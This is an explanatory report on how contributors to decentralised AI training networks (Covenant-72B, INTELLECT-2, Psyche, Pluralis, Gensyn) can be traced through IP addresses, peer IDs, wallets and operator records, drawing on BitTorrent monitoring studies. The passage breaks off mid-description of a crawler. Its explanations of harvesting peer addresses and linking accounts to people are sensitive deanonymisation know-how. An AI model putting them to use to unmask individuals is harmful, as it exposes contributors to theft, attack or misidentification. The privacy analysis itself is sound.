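# Identifying participants in peer-to-peer AI training networks from network traces

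## What identifying a participant means

In a peer-to-peer AI training network, people who may never have met train one AI model together over the internet. They provide computing power, usually from GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and some networks pay them in cryptocurrency. The people and organisations who supply and control the machines are the network's contributors. Each participating machine is a peer, and one contributor may run several.

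A peer in a training network leaves traces because it has to find other peers, fetch training data and send its results somewhere. A contributor who wants payment also needs an account to receive it, which leaves another trace. Whether these traces identify the contributor depends on what counts as identification and on who is observing. Researchers have measured this exposure extensively in BitTorrent, the anonymity network Tor and cryptocurrencies. They have hardly measured it in AI training, so many claims about training networks are based on work on those older systems.

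*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, one entity coordinates several physically distant pools of computers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community provides the computers and no central entity coordinates them. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on GPUs on different continents. Identifying contributors is a problem only in decentralised training, because in distributed training a single company knows where all its machines are.

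The definition describes a goal more than any existing system. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralised, because either the updates passed through one server or one organisation assigned the work and monitored the machines. This was still true of at least one large run in 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained its model Pluralis-8B with open participation, but with a single gatekeeper service that admitted every machine. The blockchain underneath a network can also be more centralised than it looks. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported that the founder of Covenant AI, which ran the training of Covenant-72B (described below), took the company off the Bittensor blockchain and called the promise that no single entity controls it a lie. Any remaining central point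 matters for identification because whoever runs it can keep records.

### A training round

Most of these networks work in rounds, a stretch of solitary computation followed by an exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the details for a 72-billion-parameter model whose peers each had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs:

1. All peers start from the same copy of the model, with parameters θ.
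2. For 20 minutes each peer trains alone on its assigned share of the text, taking 30 optimisation steps and ending with slightly different parameters θ′.
3. The peer computes the difference Δ = θ − θ′, known as a pseudo-gradient. Its software keeps the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096, rounds them to two bits, and carries part of what it left out into the next round. The result is more than 146 times smaller than the uncompressed version.
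4. The peer uploads this file to online storage. A validator, a program that scores the submissions, tests on small samples of data how much some of them improve the model, and selects up to 20 files.
5. Every peer downloads the selected files, averages them and subtracts the average, scaled by a step size, from θ. All now hold the same new model.

Everything after the 20 minutes of training took about 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent some 94.5% of the time computing.

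Ordinary training exchanges updates after every step, which a home connection cannot sustain. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that at a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) would need about eight days per update and some 5,000 years in all. Low-communication methods reduce both how often peers exchange updates and how much they send. DiLoCo, a 2023 method from Arthur Douillard and colleagues, let machines take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of machines, though. Going from one machine to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and by Epoch AI's naive extrapolation, a run on 10,000 machines would need six times the compute of a centralised one.

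Pluralis-8B was split into seven stages, with one stage on each GPU machine, so that consumer cards with little memory could join. Batches of text pass from stage to stage, so each machine exchanges data throughout the run rather than in one burst every twenty minutes. Anyone who looks only for periodic bursts will miss this kind of training traffic.

### How large the runs are

Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousand times less than its estimate for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs.

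The runs that developers described in 2026 do not continue that growth. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By this rule, Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and Pluralis-8B about 2.6 × 10²². Neither exceeds the range that Epoch AI had already published, and Covenant-72B was under way when Epoch AI produced that range. A larger run may have followed. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the successors to Covenant AI's project, renamed Teutonic, had committed to a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. The announcement is weak evidence that the run took place, and dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, a model from the same project, has 10 billion parameters.

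The frontier end of the comparison has shifted more. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Those models therefore took at most 210 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The gap to the strongest models may well be larger. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, and Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more. If one of them took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure Nesov tries out, the factor is about 630. A few hundredfold is therefore a better working figure for the compute gap in late 2026 than a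 thousandfold.

The gap in ability is probably larger than the FLOP figures suggest, because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to McCandlish. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as the sort of model that would have pleased a user in 2023 or 2024.

The number of participants matters more for identification than the amount of computation. The anonymity set, which is the group of candidates among whom an observer cannot tell who acted, starts small in these training networks. Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 contributing peers per round, and Pluralis-8B drew on 330 contributor machines over 40 days, while BitTorrent has millions of users. A Covenant peer also needed hardware that few households own.

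### Four levels of identification

An IP address is the number that internet routers use to decide where to deliver data. With network address translation (NAT), a home router, or an internet provider's equipment serving many customers, makes all the devices behind it appear under the same address. A distributed hash table (DHT) is a directory split among the peers. Each peer stores some of the entries, and a new peer finds other peers' addresses by querying one peer after another.

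A public key is one half of a pair of numbers. Its owner signs messages with the secret half, and anyone can check the signature with the public half. Many networks use the public key, or a number derived from it, as a peer ID, which can stay the same when the machine's IP address changes. The holder of a blockchain account also signs transactions with a secret key. The account's public identifier is its wallet address, and on most blockchains anyone can read the account's whole transaction history. Training networks have such accounts largely because they pay participants. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that they must pay, since volunteer computing at its peak had about a hundredth of the capacity that one company, Meta, planned to buy by the end of 2024.

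Identifying a contributor can mean finding any of four things. The weakest claim is to have found a *machine*, a device or server at a given IP address at a given time. A *persistent account* is a peer ID or wallet address that appears repeatedly, whoever holds it. A *customer* is the subscriber to whom an internet provider had assigned the IP address, or the party that pays a cloud company for the server. Most people would take "identified" to mean finding the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides what the machine does.

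Suppose an investigator finds a peer at an IP address belonging to a cloud company, and its peer ID matches one that has collected rewards for three months. The investigator has now identified a machine and an account. The cloud company's billing file shows that the customer is a firm that resells GPU time by the hour. But the reseller accepted cryptocurrency from somebody with a throwaway email address, so the investigator still does not know who the controller is. If the investigator also has the hour wrong, the billing file may lead to the server's previous renter.

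Even a simple count can mislead if it is taken as a count of something else, such as accounts for people. Lidin and colleagues found at least 70 distinct peer IDs in the blockchain records of their run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can change owner. But one person can also hold several IDs at once, so the number of people could be higher or lower than 70. Similarly, the Pluralis-8B run had 669 joins but only 330 contributor machines, most likely because many machines left and came back. Counting each join as a separate machine would roughly double the total.

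### Five observers

What anyone can find out depends on where they stand. The table lists typical views; individual networks differ.

| Observer | What the observer sees | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of the public blockchain | Registrations, wallet addresses, payments and their times, going back years | IP addresses, unless the network publishes them there |
| Outsider who crawls the network, asking each peer for the peers it knows until no new ones appear | IP addresses and peer IDs of the peers that answer | Peers that accept no incoming connections; customer names |
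| Peer that has joined the run | Other peers' updates, and any addresses or storage locations that members share | Customer names |
| Operator of the network, or a company that stores its files | Admission requests, connection logs, performance data | The controller behind a rented machine or a false name |
| Internet provider, or a state with access to its records | Which addresses exchanged data, when and how much; the provider's own subscribers | Peer IDs and wallets, if the traffic is encrypted |

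An observer who joins a training run can learn a lot about the other participants. In the Covenant-72B run, every participant could see where every other participant stored its updates. Operators may see more. Pluralis tracked GPU use, bandwidth and gradient values for each machine in its run. This is ordinary engineering practice, but it also produces a detailed record of behaviour. A cloud company that rents out GPUs belongs in both of the last two rows of the table, because it carries the traffic and holds the billing records.

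One person can occupy more than one row. In a network without entry checks, almost anybody can take the first three positions, and one investigator can occupy all of them in an afternoon. The last two normally require a job at the company, a court order or a break-in. A claim to have named a controller without such access deserves close scrutiny, although people sometimes reveal their identity themselves, for instance by using the same nickname in a public forum.

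### Who wants to know

Governments approach the question through their interest in regulating compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why compute appeals to regulators: large training runs need conspicuous, power-hungry facilities, states can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and FLOP can be counted. The EU's AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about twenty times the compute of Covenant-72B. Decentralised training weakens the first of these advantages. Kryś and colleagues worry that a developer could escape oversight by splitting one run into smaller jobs at several cloud companies. They think the volume of data and the IP addresses involved might reveal the link, but only if the companies share information, and that developers could probably mask the pattern. Ansari finds the same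 weakness in billing records and customer identity checks, which work inside one company but cannot track a customer who spreads the work over several.

Identifying participants also matters for stopping a run. Long uses the term "No-Off Problem" for the fact that no single party can halt a model trained by a whole network. A government that wanted to halt one would have to find and reach enough of the contributors.

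These worries mix two tasks. Detecting a run means learning that it exists, which took no effort for Pluralis-8B because the company put up a public dashboard. Identifying a run's contributors is a separate task, and it can fail even when detection is trivial. The secret run split across clouds is the reverse case. The run itself has to be found, but whoever finds it may then quickly learn its owner from customer records.

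Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised training is good or bad on balance. They acknowledge that cheap, collectively owned models could keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies, and that people might let a model train on private data that stays in their possession. They also expect the big companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain effective. Long goes further, arguing that open, shared development lowers the overall risk, but Long is a researcher at Pluralis and has a stake in that conclusion.

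Operators have a narrower interest. Long points out that where a network pays for work, somebody will try to collect payment without doing any. The validator behind Covenant-72B compared how much each peer's update helped on the text assigned to that peer and on other text. It marked down peers whose updates helped more on the other text, a sign of copied work. An operator can do this without knowing who the peers are. To stop one person from collecting five rewards for the same work, an operator needs to know that five accounts belong together, but not who controls them.

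Attackers' motives are easier to guess than to document. An attacker might target a peer because it is an expensive machine with a known address, because its contributor may hold a wallet worth stealing, or because the attacker is a rival who wants to knock it out of a run. The first and third motives require identifying only the machine, but theft by threat or deception requires identifying the person.

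Contributors have to decide which of these people they care about. A university lab that lends idle GPUs under its own name has little to lose from a crawl of the network. Someone who trains at home and keeps the rewards in one wallet has more reason to care whether a stranger could link that wallet to their home.

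## What five training networks record about contributors

The joining procedure largely determines what a contributor exposes, because the software creates keys, announces addresses and asks for accounts at that point. The same person with the same GPUs could be nearly invisible to other peers in one network and appear by username on a public web page in another. The networks' papers, documentation and code describe these procedures in some detail, but they show what the developers meant to record, which may differ from what an outsider could collect from a live run.

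Some of the five networks no longer run in the form described here. Covenant-72B is finished, and its developer has left Bittensor. INTELLECT-2 ran for two weeks in 2025. Psyche was still training its Consilience model when Lidin and colleagues wrote in 2026, and the latest run that Pluralis lists dates from September 2026. Participants remain exposed after a run ends, because a blockchain keeps its history and an operator may keep its database.

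### Bittensor and Covenant-72B

The Bittensor blockchain consists of subnets, each for one kind of AI work. Miners in a subnet do the work, validators score it, and the scores determine the miners' rewards. Covenant-72B ran on subnet 3, so its peers were miners there.

A Bittensor participant normally has two key pairs. The coldkey controls the money, and its owner can keep it on a computer that rarely goes online. The hotkey sits on the working machine and signs routine messages. The chain publicly links each hotkey to the coldkey that owns it, so five machines with separate hotkeys look like one contributor if the same coldkey owns all five hotkeys.

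Joining the Covenant-72B run created records in this order:

1. The contributor registered a hotkey on subnet 3. The chain recorded the hotkey, its coldkey and a UID, which is the number of a place in the subnet.
2. The contributor set up a storage bucket with R2, a service of the internet company Cloudflare, and supplied the bucket's location and access credentials. The peer's updates went there in each round, and every participant could see the location.

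Neither step puts an IP address on the chain, but Bittensor's serve_axon call does. According to Bittensor's *serve-axon* documentation page, the call writes a miner's public IP address and port to the chain so that validators can reach its axon, the server where it takes requests. The chain code behind the call, Bittensor's *serving.rs*, stores the address under the subnet number and hotkey, along with the current block number. Anyone who reads the chain can therefore match hotkeys to IP addresses without contacting the miners' machines.

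Covenant-72B peers probably did not have to make this call. The code accepts it only from a hotkey already registered on the subnet, so registration cannot depend on it. A lookup for a hotkey that never made the call returns zeros. Training did not need the address that the call publishes either, because peers exchanged files through their buckets and did not have to connect to each other. The subnet's software could still have published an address automatically, and some contributors may have published one by choice. The state of the chain at the time of the run would show whether each hotkey had an address published.

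A published address is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nothing in the code contacts the address to check that the hotkey's holder controls it. A miner could publish a stranger's address, by mistake or on purpose. The code does reject a few impossible values, such as port 0 and 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, but a comment from 2021 still lists the exclusion of private addresses as a to-do. A miner with a wrong address would presumably lose its rewards on a subnet where validators send requests to axons, but would lose nothing on one that exchanges everything through storage.

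Bittensor's reset_axon call stops advertising a contributor's endpoint, but the earlier call that published it remains in the chain's history, where anyone with a full copy of the chain can find it. A contributor who once published a home address should therefore assume that its link to their hotkey is permanently public.

Public addresses also expose machines to denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker sends a machine so much traffic that it cannot do its work. Miners in a subnet have a motive to attack each other because they compete for shared rewards. The open-source Bittensor package bt-ddos-shield is designed to encrypt a miner's address with the validators' public keys, so that only the subnet's validators can read it. Any of them could still leak the address. Encryption also does little for a machine whose address is already in the chain's history, unless the machine moves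 to a new address.

Bittensor also lets a miner publish a TLS certificate, which lets the two ends of a connection check each other's identity but does not hide the miner's address. The chain also stores the certificate under the miner's hotkey, so a contributor who used the same certificate with two hotkeys would link those hotkeys to each other.

Covenant-72B avoided most of this by using storage buckets, but the buckets gave Cloudflare an unusually complete view of the participants. Each bucket belongs to a Cloudflare account, with whatever name, email address and payment details its holder supplied. Cloudflare could also see which IP addresses uploaded files to a bucket and which downloaded them. Because every peer downloaded the selected files in each round, Cloudflare could have listed the addresses of nearly every peer in the run. It is not known whether Cloudflare kept such a list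 or whether anyone asked for one.

The participation figures depend on which trace the observer counts. Lidin and colleagues' minimum of 70 participants is a count of UIDs, and a count of hotkeys would also have included newcomers who took over an old UID. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates at each step, and the validator selected updates from 16.9 of them. An observer who looked only at the updates that went into the model would have missed about three in ten active peers, even though they had also registered and uploaded files.

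### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect deliberately hid contributors' addresses from other contributors when it trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The division of labour described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) made this easy, because contributors did not have to exchange anything with each other. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Contributors' machines produced the attempts, at maths and coding problems, and a cluster that the company trusted used them to update the model. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the cluster.

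A machine joined as follows:

1. The worker software checked the machine's GPU, memory, storage and internet connection.
2. It sent the hardware details and the IP address to a discovery service, a database open only to authorised parts of the system. It also registered the machine on a blockchain ledger.
3. It started a small web server and waited. The orchestrator, the central program that assigned the work, checked the discovery service for new machines and sent each one a signed invitation.
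4. Once the ledger had confirmed the invitation, the machine sent the orchestrator regular heartbeats, short messages showing that it was still running, along with performance figures.
5. The machine uploaded its answers to remote storage. Validators checked them, using computation proofs among other tests, and expelled machines whose files failed.

The discovery service's stated purpose was to make workers' IP addresses visible only to the orchestrator. It did hide them from other contributors, but the paper describes two other parts of the system that must have received them. Workers downloaded new versions of the model from relay servers, whose firewalls accepted traffic only from currently active machines, so the firewall rules were in effect a list of workers' addresses. Cloudflare also protected the system's programming interfaces. This normally means that it handles incoming connections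 and can see where they come from, so the addresses were visible to at least one supplier as well as the operator.

Workers could have passed the 62-gigabyte model among themselves instead. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against this, mainly because it would have added complexity and risked exposing workers to each other. Workers would have seen one another's IP addresses, and the company would have had to protect them against malicious behaviour and denial-of-service attacks from inside the pool.

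The paper also describes the central orchestrator and discovery service as a weakness, because either could bring down the whole system and contributors have to trust them. The plan was to replace both with a DHT. This would remove the address list from the operator's control but spread it across the peers, an exposure that the system's design had avoided when transferring the model.

The answers could also reveal which address produced them. To stop workers from picking easy problems, the software calculated each machine's selection from its cryptographic address, the step number and the number of files it had already submitted for that step. Validators repeated the calculation to check the selection. In principle, anyone with a batch of answers, the public problem set and a list of registered addresses could do the same to find which address produced the batch. This would identify a persistent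 account, but not the machine's location or owner.

### Psyche

Psyche, a network built by Nous Research, uses a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) on Solana as its coordinator. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes how the contract stores the list of participants and moves the run from one phase to the next. Anyone can read Solana, so anyone can see which accounts are participating. Some behaviour is also visible, because peers report to the coordinator when they stop receiving data from another peer, and the coordinator removes that peer after enough reports.

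The contract does not carry the training data. For that, peers connect to each other with iroh, an open-source networking library from a company called number 0. The peer ID in iroh is called a node ID. It is a 32-byte public key that the peer's own software generates, and the application uses it in place of an IP address. This can give the impression that IP addresses no longer matter, but the internet still needs them to deliver the data. The documentation of iroh, which now calls the node ID an endpoint ID, describes how the default settings turn one into the other:

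1. Each peer has a home relay, a nearby server that can forward its traffic. It publishes a signed record that connects its node ID to this relay. By default the record goes to a server run by number 0. It can also contain IP addresses but usually does not.
2. Another peer looks up the node ID through the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, and learns which relay to contact.
3. The two peers make contact through the relay, which sees the public IP address of each. They then send each other their public addresses and ports, as well as their addresses on the local network.
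4. Both send data to the other's public address at the same moment. Each firewall treats the incoming data as a reply and lets it through, and from then on the traffic flows directly.

Nous Research puts the share of connections that become direct at around 90%, compared with 70% for libp2p, the library that Pluralis uses. In a direct connection, each peer necessarily has the other's IP address. Pairs that end up relying on the relay may also have each other's addresses, because peers exchange them in step 3, before step 4 succeeds or fails.

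An ordinary peer makes many such connections. It downloads the other peers' results throughout the run, and a newcomer can fetch the model in pieces from several peers at once. Anyone who is admitted and stays for a while could therefore collect the addresses of much of the network just by taking part.

Peers encrypt the data they send through the relay, but the relay still has access to their node IDs and IP addresses, which of them are communicating, and how much data passes between them. Number 0 states that it does not record this traffic data on its own relays. Outsiders can also use the published record to guess a peer's region, because it names the peer's home relay, which is normally nearby. Number 0's public relays are in the western and eastern United States, central Europe and Singapore.

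Developers can change nearly all of these defaults. They can run their own relays and lookup server, or send the connections over Tor. They also decide how long a node ID lasts, because iroh creates a new one at every start unless the application saves the key. How Nous Research configured iroh therefore determines who holds the relay records of a Psyche run and whether a node ID can be followed for months.

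The company's control over entry may matter more than any of this. Lidin and colleagues list Consilience as a run with whitelisted participants, meaning the organisers approved them beforehand. A post on the Nous Research forum invited groups with 64 H100 GPUs to join the test network and put off smaller contributors until later. An organiser who selects participants this way probably knows who they are before their machines send anything, and few organisations have 64 H100s to spare.

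### Pluralis: from Node0 to Agora

Pluralis has relied on open enrolment from the start. Its overview page, *What is Agora?*, lists three public runs: Node0 in September 2025, Pluralis-8B in May 2026 and Pluralis-13B in September 2026. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that Node0 had more than 1,700 consumer GPUs from around the world.

The later runs use a system called Agora. Two pages of instructions, Pluralis' *Running Agora* and Pluralis' *Advanced*, together with the paper on Pluralis-8B, show what happens when a contributor joins:

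1. The contributor starts the software and enters an access token for Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An email address is optional.
2. The software creates an identity key, which gives the peer its peer ID, and detects the machine's public IP address.
3. It tests the connection, downloads part of the model and waits in a queue. The gatekeeper service, called the Authorizer, then admits the peer and issues a signed credential, which the peer must renew from time to time.
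4. The peer announces itself in the DHT under its IP address and port. In Pluralis-8B it repeated the announcement every 30 seconds for as long as it took part.
5. During training it sends performance figures to a server that Pluralis runs.

Each identity key belongs to one Hugging Face account. A contributor who tries to rejoin with the same key from another account gets an error that the peer ID is already in use by another user. A contributor who loses the key comes back under a new ID, but Pluralis can connect the two IDs if the contributor logs in with the same account. Each account may have up to five active peers, though nothing in the procedure stops a person from opening a second account.

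Other people can see much of this. Pluralis tells contributors to find their machine on the public dashboard by their Hugging Face username. The dashboard also shows where in the world the machines are, live performance data for each one, and a ranking of contributors. Avraham and colleagues write that a finished run stays viewable there permanently. Some Hugging Face profiles include a real name or an employer, and for those contributors the dashboard alone may be almost enough to identify the controller.

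The DHT contains peers' IP addresses. In Pluralis-8B, each of the model's seven stages had its own DHT, so a contributor's peer normally saw the addresses in only one stage. Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Peers reject anyone without a credential from the Authorizer, but anyone with suitable hardware and a Hugging Face account could get one. If the node ID on the dashboard corresponds to the peer ID in the DHT, as the instructions suggest, a fellow contributor could connect an IP address to a username. By default, the first GPU in a machine uses port 49200 and the second uses 49201, so two peers at the same IP address on neighbouring ports are probably on the same machine.

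Pluralis records the most about its contributors. One database holds every contributor account, the machines that belong to it and their recent activity. Entries in the DHT expire when a machine stops renewing them, so Pluralis runs a Health Monitor that joins the network, reads the DHT at fixed intervals and saves what it finds. Avraham and colleagues call these saved records the only place where the operator can reconstruct who took part over time. They built the monitor to detect faults and unauthorised machines, and a reliable history of membership is a by-product.

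The way data moves has changed from run to run, and so has the number of strangers who see a contributor's address. In Node0, a newcomer downloaded its part of the model from an existing peer, and peers averaged their updates among themselves. In Pluralis-8B, newcomers downloaded their parts from cloud storage, and only machines belonging to Pluralis did the averaging, because a contributor who dropped out halfway could spoil a round. The trainers, programs that pass data from stage to stage, also belonged to Pluralis. Contributors' training data therefore flowed to and from the company's machines, although the contributors' addresses were still in the DHT. Pluralis-13B moved back towards direct exchange by letting peers pass data between stages without central trainers. Pluralis made these changes for speed and reliability, and their effect on privacy seems to have been incidental.

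Anyone who finds an address in such a network should first check whether it belongs to the operator. A dashboard snapshot from May 2026, taken during the Pluralis-8B run that Avraham and colleagues describe, showed Pluralis supplying 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%. It showed 61 machines online, the most up to that point, so the contributors' share may well have grown afterwards.

A contributor's published address may also lead to a rented server rather than a home. Pluralis' *Quick Start* includes directions for renting a GPU from the marketplace Vast.ai, which requires a confirmed email address and a payment method. For contributors who rent this way, Vast.ai holds a customer record that neither Pluralis nor the other peers can see.

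### Gensyn RL Swarm

RL Swarm, which Gensyn opened on its test network in 2025, separates the public identifier from the personal one. On first launch, the contributor logs in with an email address through Alchemy, which provides blockchain wallets for other companies' applications. Alchemy creates the contributor's wallet and stores its keys. The software on the contributor's machine creates a separate peer key, and the wallet registers the matching peer ID on Gensyn's blockchain.

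An outsider can then see which wallet registered a peer, and Alchemy can connect the wallet to an email address. If a contributor uses the same email address for several machines, the machines all register through the same wallet, so an outsider can tell that they belong together without knowing the address. This reveals less than a public username, as long as Alchemy keeps the record private. A throwaway email address would weaken the link to a person even for Alchemy. The login doesn't hide IP addresses from other peers, because RL Swarm, like Node0, was built on Hivemind, an open-source library that lets peers find each other through a DHT.

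### Exposure to peers or to a record holder

Among these five designs, those that hide participants' IP addresses from other peers reveal them to a third party, which has to carry data between machines that do not know each other's addresses. Covenant-72B used Cloudflare's storage for this, and INTELLECT-2 used servers controlled by Prime Intellect. Psyche has no such intermediary for most of its traffic, so its peers learn each other's addresses.

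Which arrangement is safer depends on what the contributor is worried about. Someone worried about attacks from rivals is safer if peers never connect to each other directly. For someone worried about a court order, a data breach or a dishonest operator, a single complete list is more dangerous, because whoever obtains it can see every contributor. Addresses scattered among peers are harder to collect in full, but nobody can make every peer delete the addresses it has seen, while an operator can at least promise to delete its records.

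Agora has both kinds of exposure. It shows peers' addresses to other admitted peers because Pluralis wants machines to reach each other, and it keeps a central history because Pluralis wants to control who gets in. The table shows who can see which identifiers under each network's documented design, assuming iroh's default settings for Psyche.

| Network | Anyone | Other peers | Operator | Other companies |
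|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B on Bittensor | Hotkey, coldkey, UID, rewards; IP address only if the miner published one | Storage location and uploaded updates | Validator: the same, plus scores | Cloudflare: account details, IP addresses of uploads and downloads |
| INTELLECT-2 | Cryptographic address and contributions on the ledger | No IP addresses | IP address, hardware, heartbeats, logs | Cloudflare: IP addresses of machines that contact the system |
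| Psyche | Solana account, membership of a run | Node ID, IP address | Identity of the groups it approves | Relay company: node IDs, IP addresses, who connects to whom |
| Pluralis-8B on Agora | Hugging Face username, performance, rough location | Peer ID, IP address and port, normally within one stage | All of these, plus any email address given and the membership history | Hugging Face: account details; GPU marketplace: customer record |
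| Gensyn RL Swarm | Peer ID, wallet address | Peer ID, IP address | On-chain registrations | Alchemy: email address, wallet |

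## Collecting the IP addresses of peers

A peer that wants others to connect to it has to share its address with strangers, who can record it. Observers have collected addresses this way on the file-sharing network BitTorrent for about two decades, often for film and music companies. Their work shows that collecting addresses takes few resources, but also that many of the addresses collected belong to machines that were not taking part in the activity being monitored.

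### Where BitTorrent keeps its addresses

BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and the peers sharing that file (its swarm) swap pieces until everyone has all of them. A new peer usually starts by contacting a tracker, a server that lists the peers in each swarm. The tracker adds the new peer's IP address to the list and sends back up to 200 others. Connected peers can also send each other the addresses of more peers (peer exchange).

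A distributed hash table (DHT) lets peers find each other's addresses without a tracker server. *Measuring Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Wang and Kangasharju, 2013) describes BitTorrent's main DHT, which had between 15 and 27 million users depending on the time of day. Every file has a 160-bit identifier, and every peer gives itself a random 160-bit ID. The peers whose IDs are closest to a file's identifier store the addresses of the peers sharing that file. Someone looking for these addresses queries peers with IDs closer and closer to the file's identifier until one of them returns the addresses.

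Nothing in these procedures requires the person asking for addresses to want the file.

### Trusting the list or checking it

*Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks* (Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy, 2008) describes two ways a copyright holder can use a tracker's list of peers, indirect and direct detection. In indirect detection, the monitor takes the list as proof that the addresses on it are sharing the file. In direct detection, the monitor connects to each listed peer and exchanges data with it.

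The three researchers discovered by accident that enforcement agencies were relying on the list. In August 2007, their machines at the University of Washington were requesting the peers in 55,523 swarms from trackers for a separate study. The machines never uploaded or downloaded any part of a file, yet they drew 122 takedown notices, which are formal requests under US copyright law to stop sharing. In May 2008, the team deliberately tried to attract notices and received 281 more while observing 27,545 swarms, bringing the total to 403, all of them wrong.

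In the 2008 experiment, the researchers also planted other devices' addresses with trackers. Some trackers let a peer state a different address from the one it is using, a feature for peers behind proxies. Five devices that had taken no part in any file sharing received 18 notices this way: nine for three printers, five for a desktop computer and four for a wireless access point. Most trackers ignored the stated address, so the planted devices appeared in only 5.2% of swarms. Two planted addresses that no machine was using received no notices, which may mean that some agencies checked whether a machine responded at the address.

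A tracker can list a wrong address by accident. If someone closes a laptop in a café while BitTorrent is running, the software doesn't tell the tracker that it has left. The tracker keeps the address listed for a while, and the café's router may give that address to another customer in the meantime. A monitor that reads the list then would accuse the wrong person. Piatek and colleagues point out that a tracker that allows two missed check-ins, 15 minutes apart, could cause this on a network that reassigns addresses after half an hour.

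Agencies still had a practical reason to trust the list. Piatek and colleagues estimate that directly checking every peer in their 2007 study would have taken 25 terabytes of traffic in a month, compared with 2.5 terabytes for indirect monitoring. Direct checks also work only on peers that accept incoming connections. To detect the others, the monitor has to join the swarm and wait for them to connect.

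Four years later, Chothia, Cova and colleagues (2012), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Monitoring*, looked for signs that agencies had started to connect to peers. Their study covered 1,033 swarms. In 66 of them, the researchers ran clients that offered no data and recorded who contacted them. An ordinary peer reports more pieces of the file as it downloads, but some visitors reported about half of the file every time, and a different half on each visit. The researchers counted 856 suspected monitors, 69% of them in address ranges that a public blocklist attributed to anti-piracy firms. No suspected monitors appeared in the swarms sharing public-domain files. In the monitored swarms, 40% of the suspects made contact within three hours of a client's arrival.

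These monitors never requested a piece of the file, so they could show that a BitTorrent client was running at an address and which pieces it advertised, but not that it would upload any. "Direct" evidence can therefore range from an accepted connection to a verified piece of data, and the strength of a claim about a training peer depends on which of these the observer obtained.

Chothia and colleagues also found that few peers could be contacted. Only 16% of the listed peers accepted incoming connections in 2009, and only 7% did in 2011.

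### One machine, 148 million addresses

Enforcement agencies concentrated on popular films and music, but a determined observer could monitor nearly all the files being shared. In *Spying the World from your Laptop*, Le Blond, Legout and colleagues (2010) used a single machine for 103 days in 2009. Once a day it downloaded the identifiers of all the files on The Pirate Bay's trackers, which served far more peers than any others, and kept those of the 500,000 to 750,000 files that peers were actively sharing. Every two hours it requested the addresses of the peers sharing each file until it had at least 90% of the number the tracker reported. Each pass took about half an hour. By the end, the machine had collected 148 million IP addresses and linked them to 2 billion downloads.

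The team also tried to find the IP address of each new file's original uploader, and identified one for 70% of the files. In one method, they contacted the tracker within a minute of a file's publication and checked whether only one peer was there. In the other, they grouped files by the username that had published them and looked for the address that was sharing most of that user's files. Both methods produced an address for 9,243 files, and the addresses matched 99.99% of the time. This is good evidence that the methods were consistent, though both took their addresses from the same trackers.

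Heavy downloaders were much harder to identify. Le Blond and colleagues examined the 10,000 addresses that appeared with the most files, which could easily be mistaken for the 10,000 biggest downloaders. They traced 1,052 of these to what looked like monitoring firms, 174 to exit points of the Tor network, 143 to public proxies and 30 to VPNs. For most of the others, the number of files rose with the number of ports in use, which suggests that many users shared each address. Only 77 of the 10,000 addresses passed a strict test, in which an address had to use fewer than ten ports and the researchers had to be able to download data from it. The test may have excluded some real heavy downloaders.

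Researchers still use indirect monitoring. For *Breadcrumbs in the Digital Forest* (2026), a team at Tilburg University collected more than 60,000 addresses from tracker replies for 206 popular torrents, to help police spot people interested in illegal material. They then added each address's location, internet provider, signs of VPN use and entries from a website that records past downloads. These details do not show that the machine at an address shared the file, so the profiles would contain the same errors that Piatek and colleagues demonstrated in 2008.

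### How a modern crawl works

Newer peer-to-peer systems mostly have no tracker, so an observer has to assemble the list from the peers themselves. The broadest recent example is the work of Kiffer, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins*, who measured 36 blockchain networks over nine months. They ran crawlers for most of the larger ones, and each crawl went roughly like this:

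1. The crawler starts from a few known addresses, such as those built into the network's software.
2. It asks each of these peers for the peers it knows.
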